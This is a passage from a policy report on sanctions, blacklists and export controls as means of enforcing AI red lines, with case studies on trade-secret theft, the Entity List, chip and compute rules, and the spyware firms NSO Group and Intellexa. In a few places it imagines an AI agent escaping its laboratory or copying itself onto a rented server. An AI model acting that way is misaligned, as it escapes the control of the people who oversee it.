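The first case concerned Operation Zero, a St Petersburg company that trades in exploits, which are code or techniques that use software flaws to break into devices. Its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, offered millions of dollars in bounties for exploits and advertised that he sold only to customers outside NATO. The Treasury says Operation Zero acquired at least eight hacking tools that an American company had built exclusively for the US government and its allies, and sold them to at least one unauthorised user. Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for the American company, stole the tools and received millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.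 He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft in October 2025.

On 24 February 2026 the State Department used PAIPA to list Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates, which Zelenyuk allegedly used to evade sanctions, according to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The Treasury listed the same three under Executive Order 13694. It also listed Zelenyuk's assistant, two men who had worked with Operation Zero, and a rival exploit broker that one of those men had set up.

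### Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google. According to prosecutors, he began copying confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022, and in 2023 he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which developed software for training AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a promise in a Zhisuan document to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

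In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his acts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for a theft he called systematic and brazen, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding appealed.

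On 19 October the State Department listed Zhisuan under PAIPA, together with the venture firm MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. This was the second time the law had been used, and the first time against Chinese entities. MiraclePlus is the successor to the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, and its founder, Lu Qi, is a former Microsoft executive. The State Department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026), the finding does not establish that MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google.

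MiraclePlus denied having invested in Zhisuan. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, it also complained that Washington had not contacted it beforehand and said it was in talks to have the sanctions lifted. The government did not have to prove the investment to a court before freezing the firm's assets. It may not have had to show that MiraclePlus knew of the theft either. The word "knowingly" appears in PAIPA's clause on people who commit or benefit from a theft but not in its clause on people who give a theft significant financial support, though a court might read it into the second clause.

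PAIPA requires the president to impose at least five measures from a menu on each listed company. For the three affiliates, the government chose an asset freeze, a ban on large loans from American banks, separate bans on currency and banking transactions under US jurisdiction, and a ban on significant American investment. The menu also included adding a company to the Commerce Department's Entity List. OFAC gave Americans until 19 January 2027 to end their dealings with MiraclePlus and its affiliates, but gave no such period for Zhisuan. China threatened to respond.

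The immediate financial damage may be modest. Two of the affiliates are funds that invest in yuan, and an early investor in start-ups usually holds minority stakes, so the 50 percent rule would not apply to most of MiraclePlus's portfolio. The greater damage may be to later deals, if American investors avoid start-ups with MiraclePlus among their shareholders. The case is also the most useful precedent for red lines, because a state that cannot reach a developer may be able to reach its investors, who may then ask about containment before they invest.

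PAIPA could also reach executives more directly. When a company is listed, the president can also list its chief executive and directors because of the posts they hold. The annual report to Congress must assess whether they took part in the theft, but they can be listed either way. In October the State Department named only companies. PAIPA probably did not cover Ding, because it applies only to foreigners and he became a US permanent resident in 2021.

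### How often targeted sanctions work

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars and practitioners, studied the UN's targeted sanctions since the early 1990s, dividing them into more than 60 episodes, and published its main results in 2013 and 2016. It assessed whether sanctions coerced targets into changing their behaviour, constrained them by making the forbidden activity harder, or signalled that they had broken a norm. Sanctions were effective at coercion in about 10% of episodes, and at constraint and signalling in slightly more than a quarter each. The consortium counted sanctions as effective only if the UN largely achieved its aim and the sanctions contributed to it.

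Most of the targets were governments, armed groups and their backers, many of them fighting wars. A company that needs banks, foreign staff and investors has more to lose, so the rates for AI developers could be higher. The study measured what happened to targets the UN had already sanctioned, so it could not count people who behaved well because they feared being listed. That effect matters most for deterring a crossing.

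The best evidence on companies comes from Russia. *The Sword and the Shield* (2020), by the economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema, compares Russian firms that the United States and the EU sanctioned from 2014 with similar unsanctioned firms. Sanctioned firms lost between a quarter and a third of their operating revenue, about half the value of their assets and about a third of their staff relative to the others, according to the published paper and an earlier version. Losses this large suggest that a listing can inflict a real penalty on a firm with foreign business.

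Sanctioned firms that the Russian government regarded as strategic lost less than other sanctioned firms, which Ahn and Ludema attribute to state protection. Almost any government would probably regard its leading AI developers as strategic. In December 2021, the United States barred Americans from investing in the Chinese AI company SenseTime, days before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale but still raised about $740 million before the end of the month, with state-backed Chinese funds among the main buyers. Such protection costs the home state money, which may make it stricter with its developers in future, but it also weakens the threat to the managers who choose the precautions.

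### Kadi and the right to answer

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, learned in October 2001 that the UN had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets to comply with the listing. Nobody told him what the evidence was, and the UN had no court where he could appeal, so he sued in the EU's courts.

The European Court of Justice ruled for Kadi in 2008. It held that EU courts must review whether EU measures respect fundamental rights, even when they carry out a Security Council decision. It also found that the EU had breached Kadi's rights to be heard, to judicial review and to property. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons and kept him on the EU list. A lower EU court annulled the listing again in 2010. The UN removed him from its own list in 2012, and in 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the second annulment. The Court required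 the authorities to show that at least one of their reasons had a sufficiently solid factual basis, and found that none of the allegations against Kadi did.

The litigation helped persuade the Security Council to create the post of ombudsperson in 2009. The ombudsperson reviews only requests to be removed from the al-Qaeda list and its successor. An EU listing of an AI developer would have to meet the 2013 standard. The EU might have to reveal how it traced the violation to the developer, or lose the case if its intelligence services refused to disclose this.

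Governments reply that listing is preventive, so it does not need the safeguards of a criminal trial. In the February announcement on Operation Zero, which HSToday reprinted, the Treasury said sanctions are meant to improve targets' behavior, not to punish them. But in the same document the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, uses the language of punishment: "If you steal U.S. trade secrets, we will hold you accountable." PAIPA also makes a past theft the ground for listing and requires no separate finding that the target is likely to offend again.

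The reply is more convincing in some cases than in others. Freezing Operation Zero's money makes it harder for the company to buy the next stolen tool. Freezing MiraclePlus's assets over a single investment, which it denies making, prevents much less, unless the aim is to frighten other investors, in which case the government is making an example of the company. The length of a freeze also matters. In its 2010 judgment, the lower EU court asked whether a freeze of nearly ten years could still count as a temporary precaution.

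Listing an AI developer could be preventive in a fairly strict sense. A government could freeze the assets of a laboratory whose agent had escaped, publish what the laboratory must do to contain its agents, and lift the freeze once inspectors confirmed that it had done so. The threat of a freeze would still give other developers a reason to be careful. But if the laboratory fixed the problem in a month, the government would have to lift the freeze then, which might be too soon to deter anyone. A government that kept the freeze in place longer to make the penalty harsher would be punishing the laboratory, which is harder to justify without a trial.

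## Blacklists that cut off chips and computing power

An AI developer that keeps no money abroad may still depend on foreign suppliers, because training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, and companies in only a handful of countries make them. The United States uses this dependence mainly through the Commerce Department's Entity List, which bars suppliers from sending specified American goods, software and technology to named foreign parties without a licence.

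### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Entity List, and a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who goes on it. The committee needs a majority vote to add a company and a unanimous vote to remove one. According to BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk that it will. BIS does not have to warn the company or invite public comment.

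After that, anyone who wants to send the company an item covered by American export rules must apply for a licence, even if the sender is abroad. For AI companies, BIS has usually announced that it will presume against granting one. A supplier that wilfully ships without a licence commits a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. But the list does not restrict the company's finances or stop Americans from buying its products. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now also known as Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025 and raised more than $500 million from a share sale in Hong Kong a year later.

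An accident could put a laboratory on the Entity List more easily than it could lead to an asset freeze under the cyber sanctions programme, because the committee does not have to find a break-in, a theft or any intent. If a foreign laboratory's model copied itself onto a rented server, the committee could list the laboratory as long as it thought the event threatened American security. In 2021, BIS listed the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group over how customers used its software.

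### Chips made outside the United States

The list would do little if it covered only goods leaving the United States, since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by extending American export law to certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology. One version of the rule applies only to companies marked "footnote 4" on the Entity List. Another covers advanced AI chips, whoever buys them.

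Huawei's case shows how much the rule can matter. BIS put the Chinese telecoms company on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could keep making chips for it until Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020. Huawei's revenue rose in 2019 and 2020, then fell by about 29% in 2021. Part of the fall came from selling its budget phone brand, Honor, but it did so largely because of the restrictions.

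Experts still disagree about when a listing needs the footnote. On 23 November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, but left the footnote out. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia's processors. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the general rule already covers those processors, so the listing does matter, because BIS will now presume that it should refuse Megaspeed a licence. On that reading, the missing footnote matters mainly for less powerful chips.

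### Subsidiaries and successors

For most of the list's history, a legally distinct subsidiary of a listed company could keep buying. BIS listed Inspur, China's largest server maker, in 2023, but Intel and IBM soon resumed business with its subsidiaries, according to TechRepublic's *China’s AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. One subsidiary moved its registered address about two kilometres away from Inspur's. After BIS listed the supercomputer maker Sugon in 2019, former Sugon executives started Nettrix with Sugon's technology and customers. BIS did not list Nettrix and six Inspur subsidiaries until March 2025.

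In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to foreign companies under much the same 50 percent ownership test that the Treasury uses for asset freezes. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) points out that control without ownership is again not enough, so the rule would have covered Inspur's majority-owned subsidiaries but probably not Nettrix.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. In November 2025 the United States suspended it for a year in exchange for China suspending export restrictions on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the trade truce between the two countries also ends. Until the rule returns, BIS has to name each company separately, as it did with Zhipu and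 nine related firms.

### Denial as well as punishment

Estevez, who ran BIS when it listed Zhipu, used the language of punishment when he called the Entity List a tool to "shape behavior" and spoke of "consequences" for supporting China's military modernisation. But the committee may list a company for what it might do in future, and a listing works by keeping goods out of the company's hands. A developer that cannot get chips will struggle to train a larger model whether or not its managers fear the penalty, so much of the effect is what Snyder called deterrence by denial.

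Cutting off chips and computing power helps enforce red lines because it slows a developer's next model even if the developer is unrepentant. It does little about a model that has already crossed a red line, because the developer can keep running that model on the chips it has. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone else can run it too.

Denial also weakens punishment when a state applies it to everyone, because developers can then no longer avoid the penalty by behaving well. Well before November 2026, American rules required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, anywhere in the world, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Suppose a Chinese developer would lose $2 billion if it could import no chips at all, and the general rules already cost it $1.8 billion. A listing would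 then cost it only another $200 million, and that is the L that matters when its managers decide how carefully to contain an agent.

American policy has recently restored some of this difference. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports of certain chips to China with case-by-case review. An unlisted Chinese developer now has a chance of a licence that Zhipu would probably not get, so it has something to lose by being listed.

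Getting off the list takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on it even after the company has fixed the problem. Removal can also depend on diplomacy. The Federal Register (2025) notice that added Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, partly to strengthen the partnership between the United States and India.

### SenseTime, Zhipu and the firms Washington held back

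BIS first listed a group of AI companies in October 2019, when it added 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They included SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, which made facial recognition software, and iFlytek, which worked on speech technology. This is the closest the list has come to enforcing a red line on the use of AI, since mass surveillance is one of the uses campaigners want to forbid. SenseTime stayed in business, and in 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek was renting time on advanced Nvidia chips it could not buy.

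The 2025 listings concerned military use. BIS said that Zhipu and its related firms helped modernise China's military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not significantly affect its business, because it had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. In March BIS gave similar reasons for adding the Inspur subsidiaries and a non-profit laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

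By June 2026 BIS had not added any companies to the list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. In 2025 the committee approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but the Commerce Department did not publish the names, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). At least 75 of the companies awaiting listing worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. The article's sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing.

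The delay matters more for deterrence than the number of names on the list. American officials had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and using shell companies to obtain chips, and the committee had voted, but DeepSeek escaped the penalty because of trade talks in which it had no part. In the formula for precaution, this lowers q, the chance that a crossing leads to punishment, for every Chinese developer that might expect the same protection.

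In July 2026 the White House accused another Chinese company, Moonshot, of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that Moonshot allegedly used answers from Anthropic's Fable. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had built an internal system that made large-scale distillation hard to detect, and that it had Nvidia's latest servers and more computing power in Thailand. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that copied American models illegally, or to put them on the Entity List. Moonshot has told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

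On 23 November, BIS listed Megaspeed, five companies connected to it, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It did not list Moonshot or DeepSeek. Apex had paid Megaspeed and others about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba called the listing an error and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

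American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. They blacklisted it only after a scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom they suspect of spying for China, and after Bessent had complained publicly about the delay. Domestic pressure can therefore speed up a listing, just as trade talks can delay one, and a developer has to predict both to estimate its chance of punishment.

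### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese developers that could not import chips were able to rent them in Malaysia or Thailand, because the data centres' owners were not Chinese. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives companies headquartered in China, or in about twenty other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 similar chips to train the V3 model it released in December 2024, so the limit is well below what a large training run needs.

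The rule also requires a foreign data centre to get permission before it starts renting out restricted amounts of computing power, even if its chips are already installed and were bought lawfully, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission. BIS will consider applications case by case. It also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

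The computing rule applies to Chinese companies whatever they have done, so by itself it doesn't punish anyone for crossing a red line. BIS could use its reviews to change that, for example by approving rented computing only for developers that let outsiders inspect how they contain their agents, and withdrawing approval after a crossing. Chinese developers would then have a reason to be careful, though Beijing might well forbid them to accept foreign inspectors.

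### What the measures have done so far

Zhipu has continued to release models since it was blacklisted, including GLM-4.5 in July 2025, GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.4 in November 2026. GLM-5.4 builds on an older model with 750 billion parameters, and the company claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. The blacklisting did not stop Zhipu, though it might have released better models without the restrictions.

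Zhipu had planned to release its larger model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but it is late, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the same report, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Both accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, some of whom may want to show that American policy is working, or that it goes too far.

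It would be easy to credit these delays to the Entity List, but three separate measures are at work:

- The listing is the least likely cause. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for 22 months when GLM-5.5 slipped, and it had released several models in that time.
- American laboratories' own defences against distillation probably explain part of the delay so far. One of the newspaper's sources said that increasingly effective safeguards had held up GLM-5.5. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that these defences affect post-training, the stage in which a developer refines an existing model, so they hurt sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this without any government's help.
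- The overseas-computing rule threatens later models. It took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of a delay in a model due that month, but it could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. According to Chan, limits on rented computing power mostly affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities.

Moonshot's estimate of a year or longer is therefore a forecast for a complete loss of access, which BIS may not impose, but it indicates how large the penalty could be. A company that releases one major model a year while its rivals release two would soon fall behind.

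The two companies also differ in how much they depend on foreign chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. Zhipu may have turned to Huawei partly because it was on the list, in which case the listing made it harder to punish a second time. Triolo thinks 2027 will be critical for whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

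Huawei's annual research spending has risen since its listing, by its own accounts from about 132 billion yuan in 2019 to about 180 billion in 2024. Spending doesn't measure results, and Huawei might have achieved more if it had kept access to TSMC's factories. But some of the money went into replacing American technology, and Chinese developers can now buy some of the resulting products.

Export controls also hurt American suppliers. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to these controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, bank borrowing and employment fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were under no restrictions. These effects spread the penalty to companies that did nothing wrong and give the suppliers a reason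 to lobby against the next listing.

### Who could cut off an American laboratory

No other state has an equivalent of the Entity List that could do comparable damage to an American developer. Several states control something American laboratories need, but most sell it to Nvidia or TSMC rather than to the laboratories.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019. To punish a single American laboratory, the Dutch government would have to make TSMC promise not to produce chips for that laboratory, and it has no rule like the American one on foreign-made goods. Stopping all machine sales would hurt every chip buyer, including European ones, and factories could keep using their existing machines until spare parts ran out.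 ASML also makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, so the American government could retaliate by stopping production there.

Taiwan could do the most damage, because TSMC manufactures Nvidia's processors and the chips that Google and Amazon design. Taiwan has its own list of restricted foreign companies, to which it added Huawei in June 2025, so it could in principle add an American laboratory. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa over a demand that Taiwan move its representative office out of Pretoria, then suspended them within days. But Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and for help against a Chinese invasion, and it is hard to imagine a red-line violation by a model serious enough to justify risking that support.

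South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside an AI processor. Micron, an American company, makes much of the rest, so a Korean cut-off would cause a severe shortage but not end the supply. The memory goes to Nvidia and other chip designers, which would decide which customers went without chips. South Korea also relies on American troops for its defence.

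Rare earths give China strong leverage, and it has no alliance with the United States to protect. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, a requirement similar to the American rule on foreign-made goods. It suspended the requirement weeks later as part of the truce. It can also ban exports to named American companies, but AI laboratories buy little directly from China, and a general cut-off would also hit carmakers and arms manufacturers. So far the threat has worked better for holding off American restrictions than for punishing American companies. It helped to win the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and fear of a new confrontation kept DeepSeek off the Entity List.

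A state that hosts data centres can act directly against one laboratory, even without control over chips, by cutting the power, seizing the servers or refusing permission to expand. But most American laboratories do most of their computing in the United States. A laboratory that ran 5% of its computing in the host country, and doubled its total capacity every year, would replace the lost capacity in about four weeks. The host would lose the investment, and it might also face a claim under an investment treaty or lose its own supply of chips. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI is a partner in a large data centre project, needs American licences for advanced chips, except in deals among pre-approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

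## What sanctions did to the spyware makers NSO Group and Intellexa

Private companies sell governments commercial spyware, which is software for breaking into phones. The companies' home states licensed or tolerated the sales, and the United States punished the firms and some of their managers but not the home states. The first penalty is now five years old, long enough to see what became of the firms, their customers and the rest of the market.

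### NSO Group after the blacklist

Three Israelis founded NSO Group in 2010. Its product, Pegasus, can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone and camera, sometimes without the owner clicking on anything. Israel's defence ministry licenses its export. In July 2021 a group of newspapers reported that NSO's customers had apparently picked journalists, activists and politicians as targets. That November the US Commerce Department put NSO and a smaller Israeli rival, Candiru, on the Entity List, as Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reported.

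The listing hurt NSO mainly by alarming its lenders and investors. NSO owed about $500 million, and within three weeks of the listing the rating agency Moody's cut its credit rating and warned of a growing risk of default. Investors had valued NSO at about $1 billion in 2019, but by spring 2022 the consultants managing the fund that owned most of it were calling its shares worthless. That August NSO dismissed about 100 of its 700 employees, and its chief executive, Shalev Hulio, stepped down. The American defence contractor L3Harris had been negotiating to buy NSO's technology but gave up after the White House objected.

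It is hard to say how much of this the listing caused. The newspapers' revelations came first, NSO's owners were already quarrelling, and Apple sued the company later that November. According to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, Israel also cut the number of countries its firms could sell cyber tools to, from 102 to 37. That cut may have reduced NSO's sales more than the listing did, but the listing probably contributed to it, since Israel acted only weeks later.

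Debt also gave some of NSO's backers a reason to want more sales, even risky ones. According to the Financial Times in 2022, lenders complained that the consultants were keeping NSO from winning new customers, while the consultants wanted to hold back sales to governments likely to abuse Pegasus. This is a version of Shavell's problem of firms that cannot pay their penalties. Once the shares are worthless, a further penalty costs the shareholders nothing, and risky sales are the lenders' best chance of being repaid. NSO says it suspended or dropped six customers over misuse in 2022 and 2023, giving up $57 million in revenue, but outsiders cannot check this.

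Israel and NSO both tried to have the listing lifted. Israeli officials raised it with the Biden administration without success. NSO spent at least $7.6 million on American lobbyists between 2020 and 2024, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*

NSO barely survived. Its managers testified in 2025 that it had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, and that it had about $5 million in the bank while spending about $10 million a month. Yet its research budget had risen from $52 million to $59 million. The penalties destroyed most of the company's value to its owners but did not stop it from developing spyware.

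In October 2025 investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought control of NSO. They did not disclose the price, but the company described an investment of tens of millions of dollars, according to Jacobs in *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market*. The new chairman, David Friedman, who was President Trump's bankruptcy lawyer and then his ambassador to Israel, wants to sell to American police forces. NSO was still on the Entity List in June 2026, so the new owners had bought a cheap company that would be worth much more if the US government took it off the list.

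### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for using its servers to attack about 1,400 users. NSO argued that because its customers were governments, it shared the immunity that foreign governments have in American courts. The courts rejected this argument, and the Supreme Court declined to reconsider it in 2023. Israeli officials also helped NSO by seizing its documents in 2020 so that it could not hand them to WhatsApp's lawyers, according to leaked files that the Guardian reported on in 2024.

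The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable in December 2024. The following May, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton ruled that the punitive award was excessive and limited it to nine times the compensation (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). This cap was low because the compensation covered only what WhatsApp had spent responding to the attack, and nothing for the people whose phones NSO's customers had searched. NSO now owes $4.4 million, about two weeks of its spending.

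Hamilton also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users again. This looked like the heavier penalty, because NSO had told the court that such an order could put it out of business. But in June 2026, WhatsApp's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) announced that the company had caught NSO setting up test accounts. It also said that WhatsApp had disrupted attempts to lure people to malicious websites and had linked those attempts to NSO. WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt.

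In October, Judge Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp's evidence came from one Meta security engineer, who had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO tests. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he recognised them, for fear of helping spyware makers hide, and Hamilton called this "a calculated risk", according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking* (Dreid, 2026) reports that she also refused because the order stopped NSO from creating accounts but did not clearly stop it from using those it already had. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 rather than expose security information. A state that used secret methods to trace a red-line crossing would also have to choose between revealing them in court and weakening its case, and a company that wins an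 order against a developer may be unable to enforce it.

People whose phones were hacked have had less success suing NSO than WhatsApp has. In October 2026 a federal judge dismissed claims by journalists from El Salvador because they had not adequately alleged that NSO did anything wrong in California (Lyskawa, 2026, *Judge Axes Salvadoran Journalists' NSO Spying Suit*).

### Intellexa

Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, built Intellexa from 2018 as a group of companies in several countries. Its main product, the spyware Predator, came from Cytrox, a firm in North Macedonia. Dilian ran his business from Cyprus, then moved to Greece after Cypriot police investigated a surveillance van he had shown to a journalist. In 2022 a Greek financial journalist and the leader of an opposition party revealed that they had been targets of Predator. The head of Greece's intelligence service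 and the prime minister's chief of staff lost their posts.

The US government used both of its main lists against Intellexa. The Commerce Department blacklisted four of its companies in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury froze the assets of Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou and five companies, under the order on harmful cyber activity that it later used against Operation Zero. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, pointed out in a 2024 study that the list omitted five other known companies in the group. In September 2024 the Treasury added five more people and another company. The State Department had meanwhile begun denying visas to people involved in the spyware trade and to their close relatives. By April 2024 it had applied this policy to 13 people, but it did not name them, so their example could not deter others.

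Predator activity dropped for a few months. In September 2024 the security company Recorded Future reported that much of the spyware's server network was back, with an extra layer to hide which governments were using it. In 2025 the company found signs of a new customer in Mozambique. That December, Google's security researchers wrote that Intellexa was still buying or developing ways to break into phones through flaws their manufacturers did not know about. Sanctions had made the business harder to run but had not ended it.

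That same month the Treasury took Hamou and two other people off its list. It said they had petitioned for removal and shown that they were separating themselves from Intellexa. If so, the sanctions had changed their behaviour. But the Treasury published no evidence, and the three had been on the list for only 15 to 21 months. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sees "erosion" in American policy on spyware, according to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). The Biden administration had paused a contract between the US immigration enforcement agency and the spyware maker Paragon, and the Trump administration has also revived it.

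On 26 February 2026, eight weeks after Hamou's removal, an Athens court convicted her, Dilian and two other men of misdemeanours for breaching personal data. The other two were a former Intellexa manager and the owner of a company that had allegedly bought the software. WhatsApp calls this the first criminal conviction of spyware executives anywhere. The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months, of which they would serve eight years, according to Cybersecitalia's *"Predatorgate", il creatore dello spyware farà appello*. It suspended the sentences until the appeal, so none of the four has gone to prison for them.

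The trial left out the Greek state. A Supreme Court prosecutor had shelved the case against the intelligence service in 2024, and the government denies wrongdoing. Dilian says he "will not be a scapegoat" and that governments are responsible for using the technology legally, according to The Straits Times' *Intellexa founder says he plans to appeal Greek court ruling*. In July 2026 a lawyer for the victims said Dilian had told an Israeli court that he sold the spyware to Greek state authorities, as Anadolu Ajansı's *"Intellexa" firmasının, casus yazılım programını Yunanistan devleti mercilerine sattığı iddiası* reports. If that is true, Greece has so far punished the seller but not the state authorities that bought the spyware. The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026) reports that eight victims are now suing Intellexa and people linked to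 it for €1 million each.

### Customers, investors and new names

Governments still wanted spyware after Washington punished the two companies. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. NSO's Pegasus is still in use. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that a Serbian student activist's phone had been infected with it around the turn of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) adds the case of the rector of Belgrade University, a prominent supporter of the student protests.

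The best count of the market comes from two Atlantic Council studies. The first found 435 companies and people in the spyware trade up to 2023, including 49 vendors. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and found 561, with four more vendors. Only 43 of the 130 new entries dated from 2024, and many of the others had existed for years before the researchers found them, so the increase is weak evidence that the market grew through the sanctions. The study also counted a firm as still active in 2024 if the researchers found no evidence either way, so it would miss a vendor that had stopped trading without formally closing. The figures rule out a collapse in the number of known vendors starting up, but they are a poor measure of how many stopped trading.

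American investment is a clearer sign that the penalties frightened few people. Graham and colleagues found 31 American investors in spyware companies in 2024, up from 11. In 2025 the American firm Integrity Partners bought Candiru, blacklisted since 2021, for $30 million, according to *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). The blacklisting was meant to isolate Candiru but, as with NSO, it made the company cheap for an American buyer.

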